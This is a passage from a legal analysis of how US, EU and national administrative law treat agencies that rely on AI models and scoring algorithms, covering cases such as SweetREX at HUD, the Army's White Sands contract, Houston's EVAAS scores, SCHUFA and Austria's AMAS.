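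This repair can work even if the weighting first came from the vendor's tuning, because the APA does not require officials to think of their reasons themselves. If a caseworker notices that the model gives more weight to severity, considers why that might fit the statute and can defend that weighting against A's objections, the reason has become the agency's own.

Light editing does not achieve this. Tillipman warns that a model can fill a record with ratings and comparisons that nobody at the agency can defend, and that officials under time pressure may accept them instead of making their own. The draft also influences which facts the official notices. A court will struggle to detect this from a polished letter, so an agency that wants a reliable safeguard should have officials read the files before the recommendation.

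### Two plans to write rules with Gemini

In the summer of 2025, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) received a presentation on SweetREX, a tool created by an economics undergraduate. It ran mainly on Google's Gemini model. According to Goodwin and Salem, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) used it to review more than a thousand sections of HUD's regulations and reportedly to write all of the deregulatory measures at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Officials presumed its recommendations were correct, and staff who disagreed had to explain why in writing.

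This reversed the usual burden, because the APA requires an agency to explain why it changes a regulation, but HUD's staff had to write an explanation only when they wanted to leave one alone. If each justification took an hour, a reviewer who disagreed with 200 recommendations would have five weeks of work that agreeing would have avoided. The procedure alone would not make a rule unlawful, since an agency may organise its internal work as it likes and still produce a well-reasoned final rule. But it makes staff more likely to rubber-stamp recommendations, and if their written objections reached the court, they could show that the agency knew of a problem and failed to address it.

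SweetREX was part of a DOGE plan to remove half of all federal regulations by January 2026. Ascher and Lewis reported in early 2026 that the expected wave of proposals had not yet reached the White House office that reviews them. It is not confirmed whether HUD still uses the tool, or whether any court has ruled on a regulation written with its help.

*Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) draws on a ProPublica investigation from late January to describe the Department of Transportation's plan to use Gemini to write new regulations. Officials believed that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing a regulation. The department's general counsel said that getting a draft should take no more than 20 minutes, and also said "We want good enough" and "We're flooding the zone."

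A 20-minute draft is not arbitrary in itself. The department must normally still publish the proposal, consider the comments and justify the final rule, and a court will mainly examine that justification. If experts spend months checking and rewriting the draft, its origin should matter little. Ascher worries more that staff would only proofread it, and calls the argument that this breaks the law reasonable but untested. The general counsel's remarks would help a challenger show that the department cared little about quality, but the challenger would still need evidence of a defect in a particular rule. The plan's current status is unconfirmed, and so is whether any court has ruled on a regulation written this way.

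Ascher and Lewis suggest another objection, based on the rule that disqualifies an official whose mind is "unalterably closed" on a regulation. A badly prompted model might be unable to question its instructions or recognise a good comment. They know of no challenger who has met this standard against a human official. It would also apply awkwardly to a model, because the official who signs the regulation can still change course.

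### The Army's $450 million contract

The 2026 dispute over an Army contract tests several of these arguments. The Army chose Southwest Range Services to support weapons testing at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, over Trax International, whose bid was $29.4 million cheaper. Trax first challenged the award at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional watchdog that also hears disputes over federal contract awards. GAO's *TRAX International Corporation* (2026) describes how the Army had rated the two bids.

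| | Trax | Southwest Range |
|---|---|---|
| Management and staffing | 1 significant strength, 2 strengths | 2 significant strengths, 4 strengths |
| Continuity of operations | 2 strengths, 1 weakness | 3 significant strengths |
| Evaluated price | $420.0 million | $449.4 million |

The Army conceded that the weakness was a mistake. Its evaluators had criticised Trax for planning to reorganise staff by mirroring the range's own structure, but Trax said it had mentioned mirroring only once, in a different part of the proposal. GAO denied the protest on 14 May, finding that the official who made the award hadn't relied on the weakness when comparing the bids, so the error hadn't harmed Trax's chances. The ratings offer some support for that conclusion, since Trax would have trailed on both criteria even without the weakness.

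In late July, Trax sued in the Court of Federal Claims, which reviews contract awards under the APA's arbitrary-and-capricious standard. Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award* (2026) reports Trax's allegation that the weakness was a "classic AI hallucination" that nobody had checked. The Army says the official who made the award used no AI. Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army's use of AI in contract award could increase transparency* reports Trax's claim that the Army refused to say whether the evaluation board had used it.

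Trax's case would be much stronger if it could prove that a model had also assigned Southwest Range's strengths, because the official adopted the board's findings. GAO's reasoning covers one bad entry in the table, not doubts about who or what produced the rest. But so far Trax has only an inference from the kind of mistake the Army made, and human evaluators misread proposals too. As of early December 2026, no ruling in the lawsuit is confirmed.

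Other bidders have struggled to find out what happened. Salient CRGT alleged that a Defense Department body had used AI in place of its evaluators, but in January 2026 GAO treated the claim as abandoned. Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* suggests that the company lacked the information to support its claim.

A bidder may not need that information if the agency's explanation is inadequate anyway. *COFC Reminds Army to Sufficiently Document its Technical Evaluation* (Perry, 2026) describes *Eleit Technology v. United States*, also decided in January 2026, in which the Court of Federal Claims blocked an Army order because the technical evaluation contained too little explanation for the court to review it. A housing applicant who was refused without reasons could make the same argument, even if they never learned that a model had ranked the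 files.

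## What must a US agency tell the person affected?

When an agency takes away a person's benefit, job or liberty, that person may have a constitutional right to know why. The Fifth Amendment's Due Process Clause binds the federal government, and the Fourteenth Amendment's binds the states. Courts read both to require notice of a decision, reasons for it and a fair chance to contest it. People have used this right, called procedural due process, to challenge scoring formulas that they could not see or check.

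### Who has the right?

The due process clauses protect only life, liberty and property. A government benefit counts as property if the law entitles the person to it. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), the Supreme Court required a "legitimate claim of entitlement", and in *Town of Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005) it said that a benefit isn't a protected entitlement if officials may refuse it at their discretion. If a statute grants a bus pass to everyone over 65, a 70-year-old has a strong claim to one, but Applicant A, who has asked for a discretionary housing grant, probably has no such claim.

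A could argue that "those in greatest need" is a command that entitles whoever has the greatest need to the money. That argument is hard to win while the statute lets the agency decide how severity and waiting determine need. Applicants are also in a weaker position than people who already receive a benefit, because the Supreme Court has not settled whether applicants can have a protected interest. Several appeals courts have found one where the law requires payment to everyone who qualifies. Even without a protected interest, A can still rely on the APA, which generally requires a federal agency to state its grounds briefly when it denies a written application.

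Due process therefore tends to protect people most where the law leaves officials the least discretion, and so the fewest value choices. It can still protect people where officials do make value choices, because a programme may entitle someone to help but let officials judge how much.

Where a protected interest exists, courts weigh three factors from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much procedure the person is due:

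- how much the person stands to lose
- how likely the current procedure is to take it away by mistake, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce that risk
- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard

George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits. The Court held that he was not entitled to a hearing before the payments stopped, partly because such decisions usually depend on routine medical reports and he could have a full hearing afterwards.

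Suppose B already receives a housing subsidy, and so has a lot to lose, and a model recommends ending it. If the model misreads one file in twenty, showing each recipient the facts it extracted from their file would catch many of those mistakes and only require a longer letter. Holding a hearing before ending each subsidy would cost far more, although *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) requires one before officials stop welfare payments that people need to live on.

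### Houston's teacher scores

*Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a ruling by a federal trial court in Texas, concerned a secret formula from a vendor, the software company SAS. Its tool, EVAAS, compared the growth in test scores of a teacher's students with the state average and sorted teachers into five ratings. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. SAS withheld its code from both the teachers and the district, and the district never audited the scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores, even with far more access than any teacher would get.

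Mistakes were also hard to correct. The district told teachers that changing one teacher's data would mean paying to rerun the analysis for everyone and could alter other teachers' results.

Judge Stephen Smith relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. Their urine samples no longer existed, and an appeals court held that they had been entitled to test the evidence themselves. Smith held that teachers needed a similar opportunity to check their scores. He wrote that if a secret formula is incompatible with due process, the remedy is "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact", and he did not order SAS to reveal its code.

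The court ruled only that the district could not win this claim without a trial. The parties settled in October 2017. According to AFT, the national teachers' union, the district agreed to restrict its use of such scores and to pay $237,000 in legal fees and expenses.

### Idaho's care budgets

A formula that the government builds itself can fail the same test. In *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), Judge Winmill ruled on software that Idaho's health department had built to set annual care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. An assessor recorded each person's needs, and the software added or subtracted a sum for each answer. For one woman, it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, before making further adjustments.

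In July 2011, the department changed the formula's weights and many budgets fell. The notices gave the new amount but not the reason for the cut, according to a case digest by Midpage. In 2015, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld an order blocking the cuts. It said a notice must give the agency's reason in enough detail for the person to prepare a response.

Winmill then found the tool itself unreliable. The department started with 3,512 records, but faulty and missing data left only 733 to build the formula with. Its own staff estimated that 10% to 15% of participants would get inadequate budgets. When staff used to reconsider budgets by hand, they raised 62% of them.

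The trade secrecy dispute concerned a booklet of test questions that assessors used to score participants' abilities and behaviour. The publisher, Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, feared that disclosure would reduce sales and let people prepare for the test. Participants could look at specific questions and answers but not copy them, and the department kept the booklet out of appeal hearings. Winmill applied the *Mathews* factors. Assessors could easily make scoring errors, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. He found that these risks outweighed the publisher's potential loss, which a court could limit by restricting who saw the relevant pages.

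The department had already agreed to let participants and the public inspect its own formula. Winmill ordered it to plan how to improve and test the tool, let participants use the booklet in appeals, and make sure each person had someone competent to help them appeal. The participants' lawyers say in ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* that the state still hasn't introduced a fair replacement, even though the parties settled in 2016 and the court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the work.

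### Arkansas's care hours

Arkansas lost in court because it had not properly announced its home care algorithm to the public, a separate requirement from due process. Until 2016, nurses decided how many hours of home care a disabled Medicaid recipient received. The state then switched to the algorithm, which was based on a method developed by interRAI, a nonprofit network of health researchers. According to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, the recipients who sued said the change had cut their hours by 43% on average. In 2017, the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting them.

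The Arkansas Department of Human Services had published a notice of its new rules, but the notice did not explain the change in how the department would assess people. The department acknowledges that in May 2018 a trial judge barred it from using the algorithm for any recipient until it had adopted the rule properly. The Associated Press (2018) put the number of recipients at about 8,000. The department then obtained an emergency rule, and the judge held the department in contempt. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court overturned the contempt order. Chief Justice Dan Kemp dissented, writing that the department "appears to have circumvented" the earlier ruling, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette.

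Public notice lets people object to a formula's weights before anyone applies them, which an individual appeal seldom does. But a federal housing agency might not have to offer this chance unless another statute or its own regulations require it, because the APA exempts rules about grants and benefits from notice and comment. And an agency that gave a vendor's model only the words "greatest need" would have no weights to publish.

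### Wisconsin's secret risk score

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score in sentencing even though the method behind it was secret. Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included scores from COMPAS, a tool built by the company Northpointe to predict reoffending. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. Northpointe treated the way COMPAS weighs factors as a trade secret. The judge cited the scores among the reasons for refusing probation.

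Justice Ann Walsh Bradley, writing for the court, held that this did not violate due process. Loomis could see the scores and check the 21 answers about his criminal history that they were partly based on. But she ruled that COMPAS may not determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and that judges must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports must also carry written warnings, including that the weights are secret, that some studies suggest possible racial disparities, and that nobody had yet validated the tool for Wisconsin. Loomis lost because the sentencing judge had said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

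Chief Justice Patience Roggensack added that judges may "consider" the score but may not "rely" on it. This distinction may be hard to maintain in practice. The law professor Christopher Slobogin told ProPublica that a high score would still make a minimum sentence much less likely, other things being equal. Justice Shirley Abrahamson complained that the court did not understand COMPAS and had refused Northpointe's offer to file a brief about it.

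The Houston and Wisconsin rulings are compatible if due process allows less secrecy when a score has more influence on the decision. Bradley found that the sentencing judge had given COMPAS little or no weight. Smith thought it incredible that a hearing officer in Houston would disregard a score that the district used to define ineffective teachers. An agency whose officials approve nearly all of a model's recommendations is probably closer to Houston's position, unless it can show that they decided independently.

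### Does a model's own explanation count?

The four tools produced numbers, but a language model can also write a reason for any result within seconds. No US court appears to have decided whether such a reason satisfies due process. McMahon's ruling on the humanities grants comes closest, but she decided that case on other grounds.

The case does show that a generated reason can explain very little. One grant was for a history of how the plastics industry had persuaded cities to change their building codes. ChatGPT's answer was that the project related to DEI because the industry had influenced officials and affected waste management. This describes the project accurately but gives no reason for connecting it to DEI, so a historian who received it as an explanation would have little to rebut.

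A plausible explanation can mislead people. Suppose a letter tells B that the subsidy is ending because B's income rose, but the model recommended ending it because of B's clumsy writing. B appeals and proves that the income never rose. If the hearing officer must then restore the subsidy, the explanation has served its purpose, even though it misdescribed how the model worked. But if the agency runs the corrected file through the model, gets the same recommendation and sends B a new reason, B has wasted the appeal disproving a reason that made no difference to the recommendation.

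The Ninth Circuit's standard supports this distinction, because a notice can't help B prepare a response if the agency may replace its reason whenever B disproves it. An agency can check an explanation before sending it by changing the fact it cites and rerunning the model. If the model still recommends ending the subsidy in 19 of 20 runs with the lower income, income probably wasn't decisive. The check isn't conclusive, since two factors might each have been enough to produce the result.

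An official may also misjudge their own motives, but they can attend the hearing, answer questions and commit the agency to a reason. Asking the model again only produces more text, which may not match its first explanation.

The right that Smith recognised in Houston would be hard to apply to a language model. He used "accuracy" to mean that SAS had calculated a score correctly by its own method. A model that gives different answers to the same request has no single correct output to check. Access to its code would therefore help B less than a chance to rerun the file on the same version of the model with details changed.

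### Accurate, explained and still the vendor's weights

The Houston teachers also argued that EVAAS was a poor measure of good teaching. This claim received only rational-basis review, which asks whether a policy could rationally serve a legitimate purpose. Smith ruled for the district because governments may use "blunt tools which may produce only marginal results". The district had also decided for itself how much student performance counted, setting it at 50% of a teacher's appraisal from 2012 to 2014 and 30% the following year. None of the four rulings depended on whether a vendor had made a value choice that belonged to the government.

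Suppose the housing agency copies its weights from a vendor's model without considering them, then sends A a letter that accurately lists the scores, weights and totals that put B first. A would have little basis for a due process claim, even with a protected interest, but could use the letter to challenge the weights under the APA or the housing statute.

*Loomis* offers some support for keeping value choices with public officials. Bradley considered COMPAS poorly suited to deciding the length or severity of a sentence because it was not designed to address purposes of sentencing such as deterrence and retribution. By analogy, a model could supply a forecast for a housing decision but not decide how much weight to give waiting, a division that *Costle* also supports. Bradley's reasoning concerned criminal sentences in one state, however, so in a dispute about federal grants it would be persuasive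 but not binding.

People who do have a protected interest have a stronger argument under the Idaho ruling. Participants could get a larger budget on appeal only if their "health and safety" required it, but neither the legislature nor the department had defined those words, so staff applied their own judgment. Winmill held that due process required written standards. The same reasoning could require a housing agency to define "need" before cutting anyone's subsidy. The agency would then have to make at least part of the value choice itself, although a vague definition could still leave the model to determine how much each factor counts.

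Applicants might also be able to demand that an agency choose among them by clear standards. In *Holmes v. New York City Housing Authority* (1968), the Second Circuit allowed people seeking public housing to pursue a claim that the authority had chosen tenants without "ascertainable standards". The court suggested that the authority could choose among equally qualified applicants by lottery or by date of application. The decision predates *Roth*'s test for property interests, so A might not be able to rely on it today. If a court followed it, an agency that had told its model only to rank people by "greatest need" would struggle to show what standards it had applied.

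## When does EU law treat a model's advice as an unlawful transfer of discretion?

How closely officials follow advice matters more in European law than in US constitutional law. In *Consumers' Research*, the US Supreme Court required only that the agency approve the private company's figures, no matter how readily it did so. Under EU data protection law, a score that officials nearly always follow can itself count as the decision, and a public body usually needs a law that permits such automated decisions.

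Which rules apply depends on who is using the model. The Meroni doctrine limits the powers that EU institutions, such as the European Commission, may delegate to outside bodies. It doesn't apply to a housing authority in Lisbon, which is subject to Portuguese administrative law. The data protection rule applies to both, through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) for national authorities and a near-identical provision for EU institutions.

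### From a scrap levy to a failing bank

In the 1950s, the High Authority, the executive of a forerunner of the EU, ran a fund that subsidised imported scrap iron for steelmakers and was financed by a levy on them. It left much of the work, including decisions that affected the size of the levy, to two bodies founded under Belgian private law. Meroni, an Italian steel company, contested a demand for payment, and the Court of Justice annulled the demand in 1958.

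The Court held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if judges can strictly review their use against criteria the institution has set, but not a discretion wide enough to make economic policy. It explained that delegating such a discretion "replaces the choices of the delegator by the choices of the delegate" and so transfers responsibility (quoted in Patrin, 2021). If an EU institution ran the housing grant, it could fix the weights at 0.7 and 0.3 and pay a firm to do the arithmetic, but it probably could not let the firm decide how much waiting should count throughout the programme.

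The High Authority's representative could make the two bodies' decisions subject to the High Authority's approval, but the Court found that this power to refuse approval didn't give it enough control. A system in which a model's recommendations take effect unless an official stops them would have a similar weakness.

The Court has since relaxed the doctrine for the EU's own agencies. A 2012 regulation let the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) act in an emergency to restrict short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply). The United Kingdom argued that this gave ESMA too much discretion. The Court disagreed in *Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (CJEU, 2014) because conditions and criteria limited that discretion. ESMA could act only against a cross-border threat to markets or financial stability, and only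 if national authorities had not dealt with it adequately.

The ESMA ruling gives an AI vendor little help. As *Assessment ECJ Case C 270 12 and relevance for the SRM* (2014) notes, the Court first distinguished ESMA, which the EU legislature had created, from the private bodies in *Meroni*. No legislature has created a vendor to advise public bodies or given it criteria to apply. A vendor is more like the scrap bodies in *Meroni*, although, unlike them, it may not know what it is deciding.

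The *Meroni* doctrine came up again in a case about the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks. In June 2017 the Board adopted a scheme to sell Banco Popular, a Spanish bank, to Banco Santander for one euro, and the Commission endorsed it the same day. Investors who had lost their money sued the Board. In *Commission v SRB* (2024) the Court of Justice held that they had sued the wrong body, because the scheme had no binding effect until the Commission endorsed it. The Court relied on *Meroni* to explain why endorsement was needed. Rescuing or winding up a bank involves discretion, so an EU institution had to take responsibility for the discretionary parts of the scheme. According to Mondaq's *No standing without direct legal effect*, the Court repeated in a later case about the Russian bank Sberbank that such a scheme has no binding effect until the Commission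 endorses it.

In December 2025, in a case about the Latvian bank ABLV, the Court confirmed that the Single Resolution Board doesn't need an endorsement to decide *not* to use its special powers on a failing bank. The Board reported that the Court found this consistent with the *Meroni* case law. But here too, legislation had given the power to a public agency.

### Is buying advice delegation at all?

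An EU institution that used a commercial model would say that it had delegated nothing, because the model only produces a draft, which an official adopts, and only the official's act has legal effect. *Commission v SRB* supports this argument, since the Court treated even a specialised agency's detailed scheme as preparatory. But the case was about whom investors could sue, so the Court did not need to examine how closely the Commission had read the scheme before endorsing it.

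*Meroni* also held that courts cannot presume a delegation, because the institution must expressly transfer the power. Buying a software subscription does not expressly transfer any power, so an institution could argue that the doctrine doesn't apply. But an applicant could argue that the vendor's weighting determined the result even though no one had lawfully given the vendor that role.

The institution would have the stronger case if an official really adopted each recommendation. In *DIR International Film* (1998), a private association in Hamburg that helped to run a Commission programme had refused funding for film distribution. The association's decisions in practice needed the agreement of the Commission's representatives, so the EU's lower court attributed the refusals to the Commission, which had to defend them. As in the US humanities grants case, attributing the decisions to the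 public body prevents it from blaming its helper but also weakens any claim that the helper held the power.

No EU court appears to have applied *Meroni* to software. The doctrine is most likely to matter if an institution lets a vendor's model issue decisions directly, or announces that it will follow the model's rankings without review. For a model that only advises, the Court's rulings on human experts are a closer guide.

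### Relying on experts

The Technical University of Munich wanted to import a Japanese electron microscope without paying customs duty. EU rules allowed this for scientific equipment if no manufacturer in the Community made an equivalent. The Commission refused the exemption after consulting a group of experts, who considered a Philips microscope equivalent. A German court referred the case to the Court of Justice, which declared the Commission's decision invalid in 1991.

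The Commission had told the Court that it always followed the group's opinions because it had no other source of information. The Court did not hold this unlawful in itself, but reasoned that the group could do its job under those conditions only if its members had the necessary technical knowledge or took advice from people who did. Nothing showed that the members knew enough about the chemistry, biology and geography for which the university needed the microscope. The university also had no chance to explain its needs to them, and the Commission's reasons were inadequate.

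The Court added that procedural safeguards matter more when an institution has discretion, because judges then have less scope to correct the outcome. The institution must examine every relevant aspect of the case carefully and impartially, hear the person concerned and give adequate reasons.

Applied to a model, the ruling suggests that the more an institution depends on the model's advice, the more it must know about the model's competence. Good scores on general benchmarks would not be enough, just as general scientific eminence was not enough for the microscope group. The institution would need tests on realistic applications under its own rules. Pokharel and colleagues' small models, which reordered the same households from one run to the next, would probably fail such tests. The institution would need new tests after an upgrade, because its evidence would cover only the previous version.

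*Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002) deals with the opposite situation, in which an institution rejected its experts' conclusion. The EU had banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed to speed up growth, because its use might make human infections harder to treat. The official scientific committee had concluded that the evidence didn't justify a ban. Pfizer, which made the product, challenged the ban in court and lost.

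The EU's lower court held that the committee's opinion did not bind the institutions, but that they had to assess its reasoning and give reasons of a comparable scientific level for any departure from the opinion. The scientists could estimate the risk, but the institutions had to decide how much risk society should accept, because that was a political choice and the committee had neither democratic legitimacy nor political responsibility.

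This is the closest EU case law comes to the weights in the housing example. A model's forecast that A will probably be sleeping outside within a month resembles the committee's estimate of risk, and an institution may rely on it after checking that it is sound. Choosing how much weight to give waiting time resembles setting the acceptable level of risk. An institution that adopted the model's weight without considering it would leave a political choice to a system with even less public responsibility than the committee.

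But *Pfizer* is difficult to apply to language models in practice. The committee wrote an opinion whose evidence and reasoning officials could examine. A language model can write something that looks similar, but an official can't assess how the model weighted different factors if the text leaves that out.

Both rulings concern EU institutions, but the general principle of good administration also requires national authorities to examine cases carefully when they apply EU law. In a purely national housing scheme, the corresponding duties come from national law.

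### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. For years, organisations could plausibly argue that the article didn't apply if a person signed the decision, but the Court of Justice made that argument much weaker in December 2023.

SCHUFA is a private German company that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. After a lender turned her down, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained only in general terms and said that its customers made the decisions. A German court asked the Court of Justice whether SCHUFA's calculation could itself be an automated decision.

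The Court held that SCHUFA's credit score could itself be a decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to contract with the person. According to the German court, a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. The Court reasoned that if only the bank made a decision, SCHUFA's scoring would escape Article 22, leaving a gap in protection. The customer couldn't demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank generally wouldn't have the information to give one. A public body that buys access to a vendor's model often lacks the information to explain the model's recommendations too.

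Article 22 is a prohibition, so the person affected doesn't have to invoke it. The prohibition doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards. For a public authority awarding grants, authorisation by law is usually the only realistic exception.

The ruling concerned a probability, whereas a language model may produce a ranking or a written recommendation. That difference probably doesn't help the authority, because the Court read "decision" broadly and a recommendation to fund B is closer to a decision than a probability is. A neutral summary of B's file would be harder to bring within Article 22, even if its emphasis influenced the caseworker.

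SCHUFA was a separate company that calculated scores for its own business and was responsible for them under the GDPR, but this matters less than it may seem. An AI vendor that processes files only on a housing authority's instructions would normally be the authority's "processor", and the authority would remain responsible. If caseworkers drew strongly on the model's rankings, the automated decision would then be the authority's own.

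If caseworkers approve most of a model's recommendations, that is evidence that they draw strongly on it, but it isn't conclusive, because most of the cases may be easy. An authority could better answer the claim if it had tested what caseworkers decide before they see the recommendations.

### Austria's job-seeker model

Austria's courts have applied *SCHUFA* to a public authority. From 2016 the public employment service, the AMS, developed a system called AMAS that estimated a job-seeker's chance of finding work. A private research firm, Synthesis Forschung, built the statistical model, which used age group, sex, citizenship group, education, health impairments, care responsibilities, occupation, career history, the regional job market and the length of unemployment.

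AMAS sorted people into groups with high, medium or low chances. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that people in the middle group could receive intensive support of every kind, while those with low chances could use 90% to 95% of the measures but not expensive specialist training. Estimating someone's chances is a prediction, but reserving the most expensive training for people with better prospects is a value choice, which the AMS had made openly.

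The data protection authority banned the system in August 2020, shortly before advisers would have had to use it. It argued that advisers with little time for each client might routinely accept the result. A federal administrative court lifted the ban in December 2020 because the advisers had the final say.

Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, overturned that ruling in *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), two weeks after *SCHUFA*. It noted that the bank in *SCHUFA* had also had the final say. A separation between the calculation and the decision that might be purely formal could not take the calculation outside Article 22. Training and instructions might show that advisers didn't rely on AMAS alone, but AMAS could still be decisive. The lower court had not established what other factors advisers considered or how much weight they gave them, so it had to re-examine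 the facts.

The judges also found nothing in the employment service's statute that would meet Article 22's exception for decisions authorised by law, although the statute clearly allowed the service to process the data to assess people's prospects. An authority can therefore be allowed to use personal data for a task without being allowed to automate the resulting decision.

In September 2025 the lower court again ruled for the AMS. PPC Land reports that advisers had to interview each person before assessing them and were "authorized or even obliged" to depart from the AMAS result if they disagreed. They could see a detailed explanation of each classification, and the software couldn't overwrite their corrections. Offices also monitored the corrections so that they could intervene if advisers were routinely accepting the results. The court found no indication that advisers would treat AMAS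 as decisive despite these measures.

The AMS gained little from the 2025 ruling, because it had already deleted the data and abandoned the project, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. Its plan to make the system compulsory never took effect. The ruling is therefore better evidence of the safeguards an authority should design than of how advisers behave under pressure when a system is compulsory. The stricter test remains in force. In June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) again asked whether the later decision was "maßgeblich geleitet", or decisively guided, by the automated result.

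A housing authority would find it harder to copy these safeguards with a general language model. AMAS used a short, fixed list of factors. Advisers knew that the list excluded motivation, debts, addiction and housing problems, so they knew to ask about them. A caseworker who receives the recommendation "fund B" from a language model doesn't know which parts of the file affected the answer, or what the model left out.

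Article 22 protects human involvement in decisions, which only sometimes protects the public origin of the values behind them. Neither *SCHUFA* nor the Austrian litigation depended on who had chosen the weights. If a caseworker reads both files, considers the model's argument and agrees with it, there is probably no automated decision, even if the argument reflects a preference from the vendor's tuning. A formula that the authority wrote itself would still violate Article 22 if officials followed it blindly and no law authorised that.

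### Has the EU changed Article 22?

The Commission proposed amending Article 22 in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that would revise several digital laws, but the EU has not yet amended it. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban on automated decisions and make them easier. The proposal would rewrite the ban as a list of permitted cases and loosen the test for decisions based on a contract. Automated decisions based on neither a contract nor consent would still need authorisation by law, so the proposal would change less for public authorities than for banks.

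The member states' governments, meeting in the Council, seemed reluctant to change the structure of Article 22. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (March 2026) that the Council's first compromise text appeared to have dropped those changes. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, that the Council still had to negotiate with the European Parliament. It is not confirmed how the agreed position treats Article 22. Until the two institutions adopt a final text, the existing article and *SCHUFA* continue to apply.

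### France: rules that change themselves

Because Article 22 lets national law authorise automated decisions, the limits in each country's law matter a good deal. In 2018 the French parliament allowed administrations to base some individual decisions solely on an algorithm. The Constitutional Council upheld the law on 12 June 2018, but with conditions. The administration must tell the person that it used an algorithm and explain the main features on request. Anyone who appeals within the administration must receive a new decision that doesn't rest on the algorithm alone. (Rights to an explanation under EU law raise separate questions.)

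The Council also ruled that an administration may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise the rules it applies without the control and approval of the body responsible for the processing.

Taken literally, the Council's wording may not cover a commercial language model, whose internal numbers normally stay fixed while people use it. If the model's implicit weight on severity rises from 0.70 to 0.75 and A overtakes B, the vendor's employees have replaced the model with a different one; the model hasn't revised its own rules. A vendor could argue that the Council was concerned with software that keeps learning from each new case.

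That reading would leave a strange gap, since the housing authority has no more control over an update it never hears about than over a machine that teaches itself. The Council helps to close this gap by also requiring the responsible body to have command of the processing *and of how it develops*, so that it can explain in detail to each person how it handled their case. An authority that doesn't know which version ranked A and B can hardly meet that condition. If it is told about each update, tests the new version and approves it, the argument against it largely disappears, although it would still have to explain the result.

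These conditions apply to decisions based solely on an algorithm. A French authority has more freedom if its officials consider each recommendation, but if they follow the model almost automatically, an applicant can cite *SCHUFA* to argue that the officials haven't really taken part in the decision.

### Germany: no full automation of discretion

Section 35a of Germany's federal Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows an authority to fully automate a decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Under this provision, a computer could issue the bus pass to everyone over 65 if a law permitted it, but it could not make a discretionary choice between A and B, however accurate it was and whoever had built it.

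Section 35a doesn't apply to social benefits, which fall under a separate code. That code allows full automation unless something about the case calls for an official to handle it, and it doesn't mention discretion. Which code covers an emergency housing grant could therefore matter. Section 35a also applies only to fully automated decisions, so its wording doesn't cover the housing letter once an official signs it.

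But an official can sign a decision without exercising any discretion. German administrative courts don't usually replace an authority's choice with their own, but they overturn a decision if the authority failed to exercise its discretion at all. A caseworker who believed the model's ranking was binding, or who never considered departing from it, would have made that error. The applicant wouldn't need to prove that any power had passed to the vendor, which was the hardest part of the US subdelegation claim.

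*SCHUFA* could reinforce this, because if the ranking decisively guides the caseworker, it counts as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR and needs a law that authorises it. Section 35a can't provide that authorisation for discretionary decisions. An authority might therefore comply with the wording of section 35a, because an official signed the letter, and still violate the GDPR. No confirmed German judgment has applied Article 22 and section 35a together to a language model.

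Updates raise a problem of equal treatment. Under German constitutional law, an authority that has consistently exercised its discretion one way must treat similar cases alike until it has a proper reason to change its practice. Suppose it funded applicants like B all spring, and the vendor's summer update moves applicants like A ahead of them. If B asked why the practice had changed, the vendor's release of a new version would explain the change but would not be a reason connected with housing. The authority could adopt the new weighting for future cases if it decided that severity should count for more, much as *FCC v. Fox* allows in the United States.

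### Italy: discretion belongs in the design

The Italian cases began with a school reform in 2015, when the education ministry used an algorithm to assign newly recruited teachers to posts. It sent some teachers far from home to jobs they hadn't asked for, while lower-ranked colleagues got posts that these teachers would have preferred. In judgment 2270 of 2019, the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled for the teachers because nobody could explain how the algorithm had treated them.

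The judges thought automation suitable for large numbers of standardised decisions. They held that an administration cannot leave its discretion to software, and must exercise that discretion while the software is being developed. The administration has to balance the competing interests in advance and keep doing so through constant testing and updating, especially if the system learns.

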